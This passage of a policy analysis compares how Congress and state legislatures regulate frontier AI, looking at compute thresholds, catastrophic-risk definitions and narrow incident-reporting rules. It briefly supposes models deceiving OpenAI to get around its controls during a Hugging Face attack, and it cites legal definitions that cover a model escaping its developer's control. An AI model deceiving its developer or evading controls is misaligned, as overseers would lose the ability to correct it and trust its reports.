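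Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who chaired the House's AI task force in 2024, complained of a "frustratingly slow process". Members were still divided in December, a month after the midterm elections. Any bill that this Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will die, and supporters who reintroduce it will have to start over in committee with some new members.

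Both proposals were only five or six months old, younger than SB 53 and the RAISE Act were when governors signed them. But Congress had been holding hearings on advanced AI since 2023, and in that time California had passed one bill that its governor vetoed and another that became law. Agreement among legislators probably explains the difference more than procedure does. Illinois senators from both parties sponsored SB 315, and a state legislature does not have to overcome a filibuster.

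### Where delegated rules still have an advantage

Legislators can probably set the threshold themselves if a law targets the newest models from the largest companies. A company-based trigger would change slowly enough for them to revise it, and experts would advise them each year on when to do so. If a law targets a fixed level of danger, a self-adjusting definition would keep up better than any agency could, but somebody would need to publish the current compute figure for developers. Publishing that figure is a much smaller power than choosing the level of danger.

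These designs work less well against dangers that legislators did not foresee. The three state laws treat a risk as catastrophic only if a model helps create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The harm must also exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. If trading models set off a stock market crash while working as their users intended, the crash would probably not count, because it fits none of these categories and the laws exclude losses in share value.

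The list of incidents that developers must report is also narrow. The theft of a frontier model's weights would count as unauthorised access only if it led to death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 apparently hurt nobody, so it would probably have been reportable in California only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. SB 53 had by then been in force for about six months, and officials had no power to add a category for AI agents that break into another company's systems.

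New York's legislature usually finishes its main session in June. If a new danger became apparent in July 2027, members might not take up a bill until January 2028. They would finish that autumn at the pace of the RAISE Act, or in March at the pace of Illinois. An official with the power to add a category of reportable incident could do so within weeks if the statute set a short procedure.

Such a power could be limited to reporting and could lapse at the end of the next full legislative session unless members voted to keep the new category. An unnecessary category would then mean about a year of extra paperwork for a few companies. The same shortcut is harder to defend for a rule that stops a company from releasing a model, because a mistake would do far more harm.
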